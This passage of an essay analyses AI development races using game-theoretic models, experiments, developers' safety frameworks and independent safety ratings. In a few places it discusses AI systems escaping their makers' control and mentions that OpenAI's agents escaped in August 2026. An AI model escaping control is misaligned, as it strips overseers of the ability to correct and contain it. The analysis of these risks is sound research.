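So *c* need not be the same for every newcomer. In Gan's scenario it is 22 points for the third company, six for the fourth and zero for the fifth. By the entry rule, the third founder would have to think their company 66 points safer than its rivals, and the fourth 24 points. For the fifth, any safety advantage would be enough. Later founders could justify entering more easily because every company would already be moving as fast as it can. Gan's model fits the entry rule only roughly, since it lets any company cause the catastrophe, not just the winner. Its figures also describe a scenario and are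 not estimates of the real risk.

### Parfit and the prisoner's dilemma

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) calls a theory "directly collectively self-defeating" if, when everyone successfully follows it, they are certain to achieve the aims it gives them less well than if nobody had.

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two suspects each care only about their own sentence. In Parfit's version, each gets two years if neither confesses and ten if both do. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets twelve years. Confessing saves each suspect two years whatever the other does. But if both confess for this reason, each serves ten years instead of two.

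The founders seem to be in the same position. Suppose eight of them are deciding whether to join the first developer, again with *g* at ten points and *c* at one.

| What happens | Risk as one founder sees it | True risk |
|---|---|---|
| Only this founder joins | 16% | 21% |
| Nobody joins | 20% | 20% |
| All eight join | 26.9% | 28% |
| The other seven join | 27% | 27% |

By the founder's own estimates, joining is better than staying out whether or not the others join, but all eight joining is worse than none joining. This is the same order of preference as in the prisoner's dilemma. With the true risks, the dilemma disappears because joining always adds a point to the total.

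The prisoners are trapped because they want different things, and learning more about their situation wouldn't help them. The founders in the model all want the lowest possible chance of catastrophe. Parfit proves that a theory which gives everyone the same aims cannot be directly collectively self-defeating. If a group's actions together produce the best possible outcome, no member could have improved it by acting differently, so every member has successfully followed the theory. Successfully following the theory therefore never rules out the best outcome.

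The founders reasonably want to lower the risk, but they misjudge which action would do it. They resemble a man Parfit describes, who steals whenever he thinks he can get away with it and is often wrong. Parfit blames the man's incompetence, not the theory that he should look after his own interests.

This difference affects what could stop them. Prisoners need a binding agreement or a change to their sentences, while founders who truly share an aim would stay out if they learned they were no safer than anyone else.

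Real founders probably fall in between, because many of them also want money or influence. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study companies with ordinary commercial motives and find that, with enough competitors, these companies keep racing even though they expect to lose more from reaching AGI than they gain. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would affect a company whether it took part or not, so it might as well try to win. Tan gets a similar result for two developers who face the same ruin whoever causes it. The size of that ruin doesn't affect when they choose to deploy, so it doesn't deter them. Convincing these companies that they are less careful than they think would not be enough to stop them.

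### The Manhattan Trap

Governments have their own version of the entry argument, in which the United States must build superintelligence because China otherwise will. RAND has modelled the race between states as a prisoner's dilemma. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that racing is a mistake. They accept two assumptions used to justify it, but argue that these also make it extremely dangerous. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. The second is that governments understand this and act rationally to protect themselves.

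If a rival is about to gain such an advantage, it may be rational for a state to attack the rival's data centres or chip factories first. A racing state can avoid such an attack only if its rival hasn't understood the stakes, doesn't know how far its project has got, or expects to win. But a rival that hasn't understood the stakes isn't racing, a project of this size would be hard to hide, and a rival that expects to win must be so close that nobody has time to be careful.

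The advantage would also have to come from very rapid progress, because otherwise other states would keep up. Rapid progress leaves little time to work out how to control the system. A system that could defeat the world's armies would threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge could overpower their own country's institutions and end the American democracy that the race was meant to protect.

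Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets ten if both hold back and one if both race. If only one races, it gets two and the other gets nothing. Each state does best by doing what its rival does, so the states need a reliable way to check on each other.

Whether a race between states is a trust dilemma or a prisoner's dilemma depends on how governments weigh the possible outcomes. Suppose a state values victory at *W* and catastrophe at −*D*, and puts the chance of catastrophe at *p*. If its rival holds back, and mutual restraint is worth zero, the state gains from racing only if *p* is less than *W* ÷ (*W* + *D*). If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, the limit is 10 percent. A government that puts the risk at 2 percent would therefore race even against a rival that had stopped. The optimism that draws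 founders into the field could turn a trust dilemma back into a prisoner's dilemma.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reach a more cautious version of the conclusion. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and holding back alone 0. They lower mutual racing to 1 because of the added risks, which still leaves a prisoner's dilemma. They then lower racing alone to 3 because a rival could steal or sabotage the leader's work, so racing is no better than holding back if the rival holds back. They leave open whether a state should race against a rival that is certain to race, but argue that no rival is certain to, and that a state that starts racing may persuade its rival to race too.

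Other writers also reject the assumption that racing must benefit those who race. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, argued in Time in 2023 that people can win an ordinary arms race, but that the AI may win this one. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), she adds that people can race as hard as possible even if going fast is not clearly good for them. *The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, holds that a halt would serve states' own interests under certain conditions, but concedes that whether those conditions exist today is a separate question.

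In both the Manhattan Trap and the case of the nine developers, the argument for racing looks bad even to someone who accepts its assumptions. But the racers in the two cases want different things. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States believes it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and that if it doesn't, there is a 20 percent chance that China will. The United States considers Chinese domination as bad as a loss of control, so it builds.

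These percentages look like the founders' 10 and 20, but the 20 percent doesn't measure how careful China would be. If China would also lose control 10 percent of the time, the chance of losing control would be 10 percent if the United States went ahead and only 2 percent if it held back. Accurate beliefs about safety would not end this race. Similarly, if founders fear a rival's power, as OpenAI's did, and count the rival's victory as a disaster in itself, evidence that the rival is careful won't reassure them.

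Even people who share an aim and know the facts may have to coordinate to reach the best outcome. Parfit gives an example in which each of two people does the best thing possible given what the other is doing, yet together they get only the third-best result. Two careful developers could similarly keep racing because neither can improve matters by slowing down alone.

### What the model leaves out

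New companies seldom have as good a chance of winning as established ones. A founder who gives a new company a 2 percent chance would expect it to remove only 0.2 of a point of risk, and should stay out if the hurry its entry causes would add a whole point. But founders may overrate their chances of winning as well as their care, as most of the business owners surveyed in 1985 seem to have done. If every founder expects a 30 percent chance of winning regardless of how many competitors there are, each expects to remove three points, and companies keep entering after the ninth.

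The newcomers may also really be safer. Suppose the first developer's victory carries a 20 percent risk and each newcomer's carries 10 percent, and that each newcomer adds one percentage point to the total risk by increasing the hurry, as before. The risk is then 16 percent with two developers, 15.3 with three and 15.5 with four, so it is lowest with three. Founders who recognised one another's care would stop there. If each founder believes that only their own company is careful, companies keep entering until there are nine, and the risk rises to 19.1 percent. That is still slightly lower than with the first developer alone, so the entry argument can be right on average and still bring in far too many companies.

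A careful company might slow its rivals down, which would make *c* negative. This is the entry argument's best chance of being right, and economic models give it some support. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public project could improve matters in some circumstances, and that a company that convincingly commits to moving slowly can lead others to slow down too. In Gan's scenario, if one of three companies slows to the pace that would be best for all three together, the other two cut their capability research from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. But Gan's company is already in the race, so this is a reason to slow down rather than to join. A newcomer would also need more than its founder's private certainty to convince rivals that it will stay slow.

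Companies also affect the risk through politics. Suppose a law could halve a 21 percent risk, and a new company's support makes the law ten percentage points more likely to pass. That support lowers the risk by about one percentage point on average, enough to offset the risk added by the hurry. But extra companies also make voluntary agreements harder to reach. In the earlier example of a worthwhile pause that needs every developer's consent, the chance that at least one wrongly refuses is 29 percent with two developers and 79 percent with nine.

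The model's most generous assumption may be that a second company adds only one point. A developer with no rivals could take its time. Gan's main model starts with two companies, but with just one, its formula for the pace of development becomes the same as under a rule that binds the whole industry. The most dangerous stage of development would then take 69 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe would be 6 percent instead of 53. Even if only the winner's system mattered and a win by the second company carried no risk, the total risk with two companies would still be about 26 percent. On these numbers, nobody could be careful enough to justify becoming the second developer. It is much less clear that Google would have taken its time without OpenAI, since some other company might soon have hurried it.

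## How fear of careless rivals weakens a developer's own safety work

In the calculations so far, each developer had a fixed level of care, such as one that leaves a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins, and each extra competitor added some time pressure. Real developers choose how careful to be and can revise that choice during the race. A developer that believes its rivals are careless has a reason to be less careful itself, because every month it spends on testing makes them more likely to finish first.

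Suppose some founders expect a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if they win and 20 percent if a rival does. To stay ahead, they shorten their tests, which raises their own figure to 16 percent. The safety gap, *g*, shrinks from ten percentage points to four, although the rival's risk hasn't changed. If the company has a one in five chance of taking the rival's place, it now lowers the overall risk of catastrophe by 0.8 points instead of two. The founders may never notice, because each cut in testing seemed safer than letting the careless rival win.

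### The race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models how far teams would cut safety in a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30 percent chance of a disaster that ruins everyone.

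A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how bad the team thinks a rival's victory is compared with a disaster. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In an example with two teams that know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.2 and *e* is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety of 0.6 and the runner-up lets it win, the runner-up can expect a payoff of 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3. But it can overtake by setting its own safety just under 0.4, and winning that way is worth almost 0.4. So the runner-up overtakes, and the leader has to cut its own safety in reply.

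The cuts stop when the leader's safety reaches 0.4. To win, the runner-up would then have to go below 0.2, and letting the leader win is also worth 0.2. The leader wins with a 60 percent chance of disaster. In general, when the lead is smaller than *e*,

leader's safety = lead ÷ *e*.

With the same lead and an enmity of 0.25, the leader's safety is 0.8 and the risk is 20 percent, but an enmity of 1 raises the risk to 80 percent. With no enmity, both teams take every precaution.

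### Distrust has the same effect as enmity

Armstrong and colleagues were thinking mainly of teams with conflicting goals, but *e* can also stand for distrust of a rival's care. Teams that fear only disaster, and would be equally happy with anyone's success, might each believe that a rival taking the same precautions is less likely to succeed than they are, perhaps because they think the rival's tests are sloppy. Suppose a team expects its own AI to work with probability *s* and a rival's with probability (1 − *e*) × *s*, so that the perceived safety gap is *e* × *s*. It then values the two outcomes exactly as a hostile team would, and cuts its safety just as far.

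Founders who put the risk at 10 percent for themselves and 20 percent for a rival expect success 90 and 80 percent of the time, which makes *e* about 0.11. The table shows the average chance of disaster under Armstrong and colleagues' formula, for this case and for stronger distrust, when µ is 1 and all teams know one another's capabilities.

| Enmity or distrust (*e*) | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
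| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.11 | 11% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 42% | 67% |
| 1 | 67% | 83% |

In this version, no team starts out careless, and all of them would take full precautions if they trusted each other. Two teams that each wrongly see a ten-point gap create an 11 percent risk where there would otherwise be none, and five create a 24 percent risk. Each team can then see its rivals skipping precautions and conclude that it was right about them.

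The model understates the risk by assuming that a team can achieve complete safety if it works slowly enough. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that nobody yet knows how to make superintelligence safe, however slowly they work, the risk doesn't fall to zero even among teams that trust each other.

How to lower *e* depends on whether it comes from rivalry or from distrust. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model a promise by every developer to give away part of its winnings. Suppose two teams with an enmity of 1 each pledge half, and value the donated money as much as they would value having it themselves. Their effective enmity falls to 0.5, and the risk in the table falls from 67 to 42 percent. But the pledge helps only with rivalry over the prize, because a developer that expects its rival's AI to cause a catastrophe doesn't expect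 there to be any winnings to share.

### When more rivals and more information make things worse

With more teams, the runner-up is usually closer behind the leader, so the leader must give up more safety to stay ahead. Armstrong and colleagues found one exception, which can occur when teams know only their own capability. Only the weaker teams then cut corners on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win a crowded race. If capability also matters much more than cutting corners, extra teams can lower the risk. With µ at 5 and *e* at 0.5, for example, the risk falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five.

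The model's most surprising result is that the race is safest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, because no team can then tell whether cutting corners would help it win. The effect of teams learning their rivals' capabilities as well as their own is less clear. These are the model's figures for two teams.

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows both |
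|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In the first row, knowing the rival's capability makes the race safer, although Armstrong and colleagues summarise the result as "the more teams know, the greater the danger".

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) limits the result further. In its model, the highest score doesn't always win. A better score only improves a state's chances, and a parameter called decisiveness sets by how much. When two states learn each other's capabilities, they may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. In the paper's main example, which has an enmity of 0.9, the second effect outweighs the first only when decisiveness is above about 6. At that level, a state ahead by 0.1 wins 65 percent of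 the time, and a state that drops all its precautions against an equally capable and fully careful rival wins more than 99 percent of the time. If winning depends more on luck than that, openness between rivals is safer than secrecy.

So developers can't cite the 2013 result as a general reason to hide their progress. They would have to show that small leads in AI decide who wins, and nobody knows whether they do.

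Emery-Xu and colleagues also model a race in which the losing side can cause a disaster, for instance through its own tests. Both sides then take even less care, because each side's precautions protect it from only part of the danger. AI development seems to fit this version better than the original, since several developers train and test powerful systems at the same time. For example, OpenAI had not won the race when its agents escaped in August 2026.

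### The economics of splitting an industry

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without assuming any enmity between companies. They suppose that an industry has a fixed pool of resources, such as people and computers, which its companies divide between speed and safety. When more companies share the pool, more of it goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe when it does. A company that owned the whole pool would gain from speed only by getting AGI earlier, but a company with rivals also gains by getting it before they do.

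This matters to the argument for starting a new safety-focused company, because such a company draws on the same pool of safety researchers. When Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, they may have moved some of those researchers to a company that valued them more, but they also gave both companies another rival. In this model, the split by itself makes both companies spend a smaller share of their resources on safety.

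When the number of companies exceeds a critical level, they race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. Giving companies more resources always brings AGI sooner. The extra resources can make AGI safer when the number of companies is below that level, but make it more dangerous when the number is above it. A government that restricted computer chips in a market with few companies might therefore increase the risk. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that governments might do better to limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain.

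Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues think a cautious public project could help. Founders who use the entry argument claim the same role for themselves, but a private company has investors to repay and products to sell, so its rivals have less reason to believe it will stay slow.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can also make companies too cautious. In their model, two companies each decide whether to release an AI system now or later. Releasing it early wins customers and shows whether it is safe. A company that waits can test its system privately, but the tests may be wrong. The two systems are similar, so an accident with one suggests that the other may also be unsafe.

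If private tests are good and early release brings a large advantage, both companies may release too soon. If the tests are poor, each may wait for the other to take the risk so that it can learn from the result. Fewer companies then release early than would maximize their combined earnings. As the chance that the technology is unsafe rises, the companies go from releasing too soon to waiting too long. When the risk is very high, neither releases early, and competition makes no difference.

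This finding is a counterexample to the idea that competition always makes developers rush, but it depends on a company being able to withdraw an unsafe system before the system does further harm. Nobody can learn from a rival's mistake if the mistake causes human extinction. "Entry" here means releasing a product, so the finding doesn't imply that the world has too few AI developers.

Choi and colleagues describe another case that fits distrustful developers well, a race driven by "fear of missing out". Each company would wait if it expected the other to wait, and releases early only because it expects the other to release early. Two such companies could have the same technology, costs and customers as two companies that wait, and differ from them only in what they expect of each other.

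### An experiment on falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested whether people behave this way in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, which paired online recruits as rival technology companies. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

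A winner who had made unsafe choices could lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The loser faced no such risk.

Players were tempted to choose unsafe development because doing so even once could raise their expected winnings. In a nine-round game, two players who always chose safely would get 59 units each. Even with the maximum risk at 90 percent, a player who made one unsafe choice against an opponent who always chose safely would win the whole prize, with a 10 percent chance of losing it, and could expect about 99 units. But if both players chose unsafe development in every round, each could expect only about seven.

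The main analysis included 338 of the 471 people recruited. They chose unsafe development 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. The data did not support either of the predictions Fernández Domingos and Han had made in advance: that players would be safer at 90 percent than at 60, and that people's general taste for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, would influence their decisions.

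The findings about rivals came from unplanned analyses. The clearest is that players copied each other. A player's odds of choosing unsafe development were roughly twice as high if the opponent had just chosen it. The effect in the title is weaker. When both players had just chosen safe development, being a step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. That result was barely statistically significant, and not significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen unsafe development, the pattern disappeared or reversed.

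The experiment therefore gives better evidence that people match a rival's carelessness than that they panic when they fall behind. It can't show that competition caused the unsafe choices, since every player had a rival. The players also risked only their own small winnings, and they saw exactly what their opponents had done, whereas developers mostly guess what their rivals are doing. A closer test would be to tell some players, truthfully or not, that their opponent tended to be careless, and measure how much less safely they played than the others from the first round.

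In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven AI models play the same game and extended it to as many as five players. The models differed in how they responded to rivals and to falling behind, and adding players had no consistent effect. Some models could recite the rules but lost track of the score, so their choices are weak evidence of how companies behave.

### What developers have written about their rivals

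Large AI developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards they will apply. Several have reserved the right to do less if their rivals do less. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Anthropic wrote in a footnote to its 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy that it might lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection.

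Each company had a defence. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risk had really changed, announce any adjustment, make sure the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall danger, and remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind argued that some safeguards do little good unless the whole field uses them. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would be small by then, and said it would acknowledge the danger publicly and press the American government to act.

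These defences work better for some dangers than for others. If a criminal can already get help with a biological weapon from one company's model, a second unguarded model adds little danger. But if the danger is that a system escapes its makers' control, each system is another chance for that to happen. If two systems each carry an independent 5 percent risk of escape, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 10 percent, so a rival's carelessness hardly reduces the harm from a developer's own carelessness.

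The clauses also leave each company to judge whether its rivals' safeguards are good enough, a judgement that people tend to get wrong in their own favour. A company that underrates a rival's care could lower its safeguards in good faith, and the rival could then cite this as a reason to lower its own.

In early 2026, Anthropic went further and removed its commitment to pause development if its safety measures didn't keep up. According to Futures Garden's *The AI Race*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, explained that it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the new policy, Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It still planned to delay development if it was leading the race and thought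 the risk of catastrophe was significant.

That condition closely resembles Armstrong and colleagues' formula, in which a team can be only as safe as its lead allows. Anthropic may be right that a pause by one company would achieve little. But its founders had offered the company as an example for others to follow, and a promise to pause was most useful as an example when rivals weren't pausing. Kaplan's explanation is the clearest statement by a developer that competition changed its safety commitments, though he was talking about how fast rivals were moving, not how careful they were.

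Some evidence points the other way. OpenAI paused some of its frontier work in August 2026 without waiting for its rivals to do the same. Weakening a written promise also doesn't prove that a company has become less careful in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers who delay a release for more testing risk losing customers to less cautious competitors. It also notes that there is little evidence on how well voluntary safety measures work over the long term.

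### Whether AI is really a race

All of this assumes that going faster helps the developer that does it. Grace asks whether AI is an arms race or whether people are just racing. She imagines champions playing chess as hard as they can at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. Their effort doesn't make it a chess tournament. She compares AI developers to cities, each hurrying to drag a giant wooden horse through its gates before its enemies can, without knowing whether the horse holds treasure or soldiers.

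The difference matters because people use the race to justify imposing great risks on others and giving up on agreements. Both justifications assume that going fast brings real rewards. If it doesn't, the rivals are making a mistake, and someone might persuade them to stop.

RAND's model suggests instead that incentives will continue to favour faster development. Under the 2013 model, both views can be right about different developers. A developer has a real reason to hurry if it would lose money or power to a rival, but not if it hurries only because it mistakenly believes its rivals are careless.

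### The German atomic bomb

The best-known case of scientists hurrying because of a mistaken belief about a rival is the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022), co-written by the catastrophic-risk researcher Haydn Belfield, describes what happened. Most of the scientists who pressed for the bomb, including Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard, feared that Nazi Germany was building one. But Hitler decided against an all-out effort in June 1942. His armaments chief, Albert Speer, and the German physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the materials and workers elsewhere.

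The Americans didn't know this. By 1944 the project was using 0.4 percent of the country's economic output. Fear of Germany also affected how they handled the project's dangers. The physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth, and he privately urged the government to wait for more calculations and tests. His colleagues showed that this was very unlikely, but Teller and some of the others stayed worried until the first test in July 1945. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the government put speed before safety partly because it was uncertain about Germany's progress. By some accounts, the German physicists couldn't rule out the same danger, and this counted against their own project.

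Belfield and his co-author think the scientists were "surely right" to push for the bomb, given how little they knew in 1942. But better intelligence might have delayed nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union could not have built its own so quickly without stealing American secrets. Einstein later said he "would have done nothing for the bomb" if he had known the Germans would fail.

The scientists were right that a German victory would be terrible, but wrong to think Germany was racing at all. An AI founder could make the same mistake about a rival company or China, even if they judged fairly how careful that rival would be. Rivals may also encourage the mistake. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 the United States had about 40 long-range missiles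 and learned that the Soviet Union had four. Belfield and his co-author warn that such errors may be especially likely with AI, because software is hard to inspect and progress is easy to fake.

The Manhattan Project continued after it became clear, by late 1944, that Germany had abandoned its bomb. Many of its scientists had joined because of the German threat, but very few besides Joseph Rotblat left.

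## What would show that a developer really is safer

Developers differ in how they work, so one of those who used the entry argument may have been right. But that developer would still need a way to know it was right, and so would everyone else.

### What conviction is worth

Suppose one of five developers is the safest, and each sincerely believes that it is the one. A developer that knows nothing else should put its own chance at 20 percent, because it would feel just as sure if it were wrong. Even if the safest developer is a little more likely than the others to be convinced, that doesn't help once all five are convinced, since the same reasoning then favours each of them equally.

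To get above 20 percent, a developer needs evidence that would be less likely to exist if a rival were the safest. The rule for combining the two is

new odds = old odds × how many times likelier the evidence is if this developer is the safest.

A 20 percent chance that a developer is the safest is odds of 1 to 4. Evidence that is four times as likely if the developer is the safest as if it isn't raises the odds to 4 to 4, or 50 percent. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength raises the chance to 80 percent. Going from 20 to 90 percent would take evidence that is 36 times as likely if the developer is the safest.

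If five developers are equally likely to be the safest, each starts with a 20 percent chance. An inspection that the safest developer passes 80 percent of the time, and each of the others 20 percent of the time, would raise that chance to 50 percent for a developer that passes. A mission statement about safety wouldn't raise it, because careless companies can write one too. If one rival also passes and the other results are unknown, the developer's chance falls to 36 percent, and if all four rivals pass, it returns to 20 percent.

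Even a developer that is probably the safest may not be much safer than its rivals. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent if the safest developer wins and 20 percent if any other does. The perceived safety gap, *g*, should then depend on how sure the developer can be that it is the safest.

| Chance of being the safest | Risk if this developer wins | Risk if a given rival wins | *g* |
|---|---|---|---|
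| 20% | 18% | 18% | 0 points |
| 50% | 15% | 18.8% | 3.8 |
| 80% | 12% | 19.5% | 7.5 |
| 100% | 10% | 20% | 10 |

A founder who claims the full ten points is therefore claiming to be certain.

### Two developers that each call the other careless

Suppose developer A puts the risk at 10 percent if A wins and 20 percent if developer B wins, while B believes the reverse. They can't both be right, and each knows the other's estimates.

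A theorem that the economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 implies that two ideally rational people, A and B, could not keep disagreeing about which of them is more careful. The theorem assumes that they start with the same probabilities, revise them correctly as they learn things, and have common knowledge of their current estimates, meaning that each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows this, and so on. Their estimates must then be equal, even if they have never shared the evidence behind them. Roughly, if B is as rational as A and still thinks A is careless after hearing A's view, B must know something that A doesn't, and A should take that into account.

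If A and B keep calling each other careless, at least one assumption must be false. Their estimates may not be common knowledge, since a company's remarks about a rival also help it recruit staff and raise money, and the rival will discount them. They may have revised their beliefs badly. They may also have started with different beliefs, but that doesn't make the disagreement more reasonable. An engineer at A who had taken a job at B instead would probably now think A was the careless one, and which company made the first offer isn't evidence about safety.

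Philosophers have asked what people who fall short of Aumann's ideal should do when they disagree. In an example from David Christensen, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic split a restaurant bill in their heads. One calculates a share of $43 and the other $45. Christensen thinks both should become much less sure of their answers and treat the two as about equally likely. If A and B follow this advice, each gives the other's estimates as much weight as its own, so both put the risk at 15 percent whoever wins, and *g* is zero. If each gives its own estimates three times as much weight as the other's, A puts the risk at 12.5 percent if it wins and 17.5 percent if B wins, and B does the reverse. They still contradict each other, but the gap is five points instead of ten.

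This advice is meant for equals. Adam Elga, another philosopher who defends it, allows people to give less weight to the view of someone they would have judged less reliable before the disagreement arose. He also points out that people who disagree about a whole cluster of related questions may have no neutral way to decide whether they are equals. Developers often disagree this broadly, for example about how hard alignment is, whether published weights are dangerous and what "safe" means. When they do, the advice to meet halfway requires much less of them.

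Thomas Kelly has defended a steadfast view, which holds that what people should believe depends on what their evidence really supports. Someone who has reasoned correctly needn't abandon the conclusion just because an equally able person has made a mistake. If A has read its own test results correctly, it may stick to 10 percent. But B, having misread its results, will feel just as entitled to stand firm. The steadfast view may justify the developer that is right, but it doesn't help anyone identify that developer, including the public, which bears most of the risk.

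Much of the dispute is about evidence that only one side has. Each developer knows about its own near misses and postponed launches, but not the other's. Both could show their records to an inspector they trust. If developer A offers and developer B refuses, that is some evidence that A is safer, though B may only be protecting trade secrets.

### Shrinking a noisy estimate

A developer that can't compare records with its rivals can still correct its estimate for error. A student who comes top in one exam usually does a little less well in the next, because a top mark tends to reflect some luck as well as ability. A large perceived safety gap is similarly likely to contain some error in the developer's favour. The standard correction shrinks the estimate towards the average:

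best guess = average real gap + *r* × (perceived gap − average perceived gap),

where *r* is the share of the variation in perceived gaps that comes from real differences. The average real gap is zero, because any advantage A has over B is a disadvantage of the same size for B. Assume for now that the average perceived gap is also zero. If *r* is 30 percent, a perceived gap of ten points becomes three.

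The 30 percent is an illustration, since nobody has measured *r* for AI developers. It would be about right if real gaps were typically three points from zero and errors of judgement were typically 4.6 points. The variation depends on the squares of these numbers, 9 and about 21, and 9 is about 30 percent of their sum.

In the entry model, where each newcomer adds one point of risk by making everyone hurry, this correction stops the field at two developers instead of nine, and the true risk is 21 percent instead of 28. The second founder now expects to remove 1.5 points by joining and add one, so still joins. The third expects to remove one point and add one, so has no reason to join.

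So far the correction covers only random errors. If founders generally overrate themselves, the average perceived gap is above zero, and a founder should subtract that average before applying the correction. Suppose the typical founder sees a gap of six points in their own favour. For a founder who sees ten points, only four then set them apart from the others, and 30 percent of four is 1.2. In the entry model, even the second founder should stay out.

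An estimate based on better evidence needs less shrinking. If four unbiased assessors make independent errors, each as large as the founder's, and their estimates of the gap average ten points, *r* rises to 63 percent and the best guess to 6.3 points. The improvement would be smaller if they all relied on the same company documents, because their errors would be partly the same.

### The independent ratings

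The most detailed outside comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. Seven experts on AI and its governance graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. They used evidence up to 3 June from public documents, news reports, test results and a 35-question survey. Each reviewer graded only the areas they knew well and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each area, then averaged the areas to get an overall score, on a scale where 4.0 is an A.

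| Developer | Overall grade | Score | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

These grades are evidence that developers differ on safety. Anthropic led in five of the six areas. Reviewers found no sign of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and DeepSeek and Mistral have published no safety framework. If the choice were between Anthropic and xAI, a founder of Anthropic could cite these grades as evidence that Anthropic is the safer developer.

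But *g* is a difference in the chance of catastrophe, and the last column comes closest to measuring that. Anthropic and OpenAI, whose founders fell out over trust, have the same grade there, and six other companies can't be told apart because they all have an F. The grades are also based on plans and activity, such as published strategies, internal monitoring, safety research and help for outside researchers. The reviewers found that even the top three had "no explicit safety strategy" and placed them higher because of their own research and their support for outside research. The Future of Life Institute also reports a complaint that some companies present their products as safer than the alternatives when the differences are marginal for the largest risks.

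Much of the rest measures what companies disclose. The institute concedes that it can't verify their claims, that it can't easily tell poor disclosure from poor practice, and that its method may undervalue a good safety culture. It couldn't assess how much companies invest in protecting their models' weights from theft, because they rarely publish this. On one indicator, companies get credit if their leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks. Most founders who use the entry argument could earn that credit, whatever their company does.

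The index keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how closely the reviewers agreed, which would be a first step towards estimating *r*. A second rating might not be independent either. For safety frameworks, the index takes its indicators and some of its evidence from SaferAI, a nonprofit that publishes its own rankings of those frameworks, so agreement between the two ratings would be weaker evidence than it seems.

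Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai completed the survey, and the other four companies did not. Mistral, which came last and had complained that the index penalises open models, told Axios that its customers can build in whatever safety controls they need. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, said the survey was already affecting companies' internal discussions. Axios also noted that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Such a panel may grade every company harshly, which wouldn't change the gaps between them, but the gaps could change if reviewers were kinder to companies whose leaders talk about the dangers as the reviewers do.

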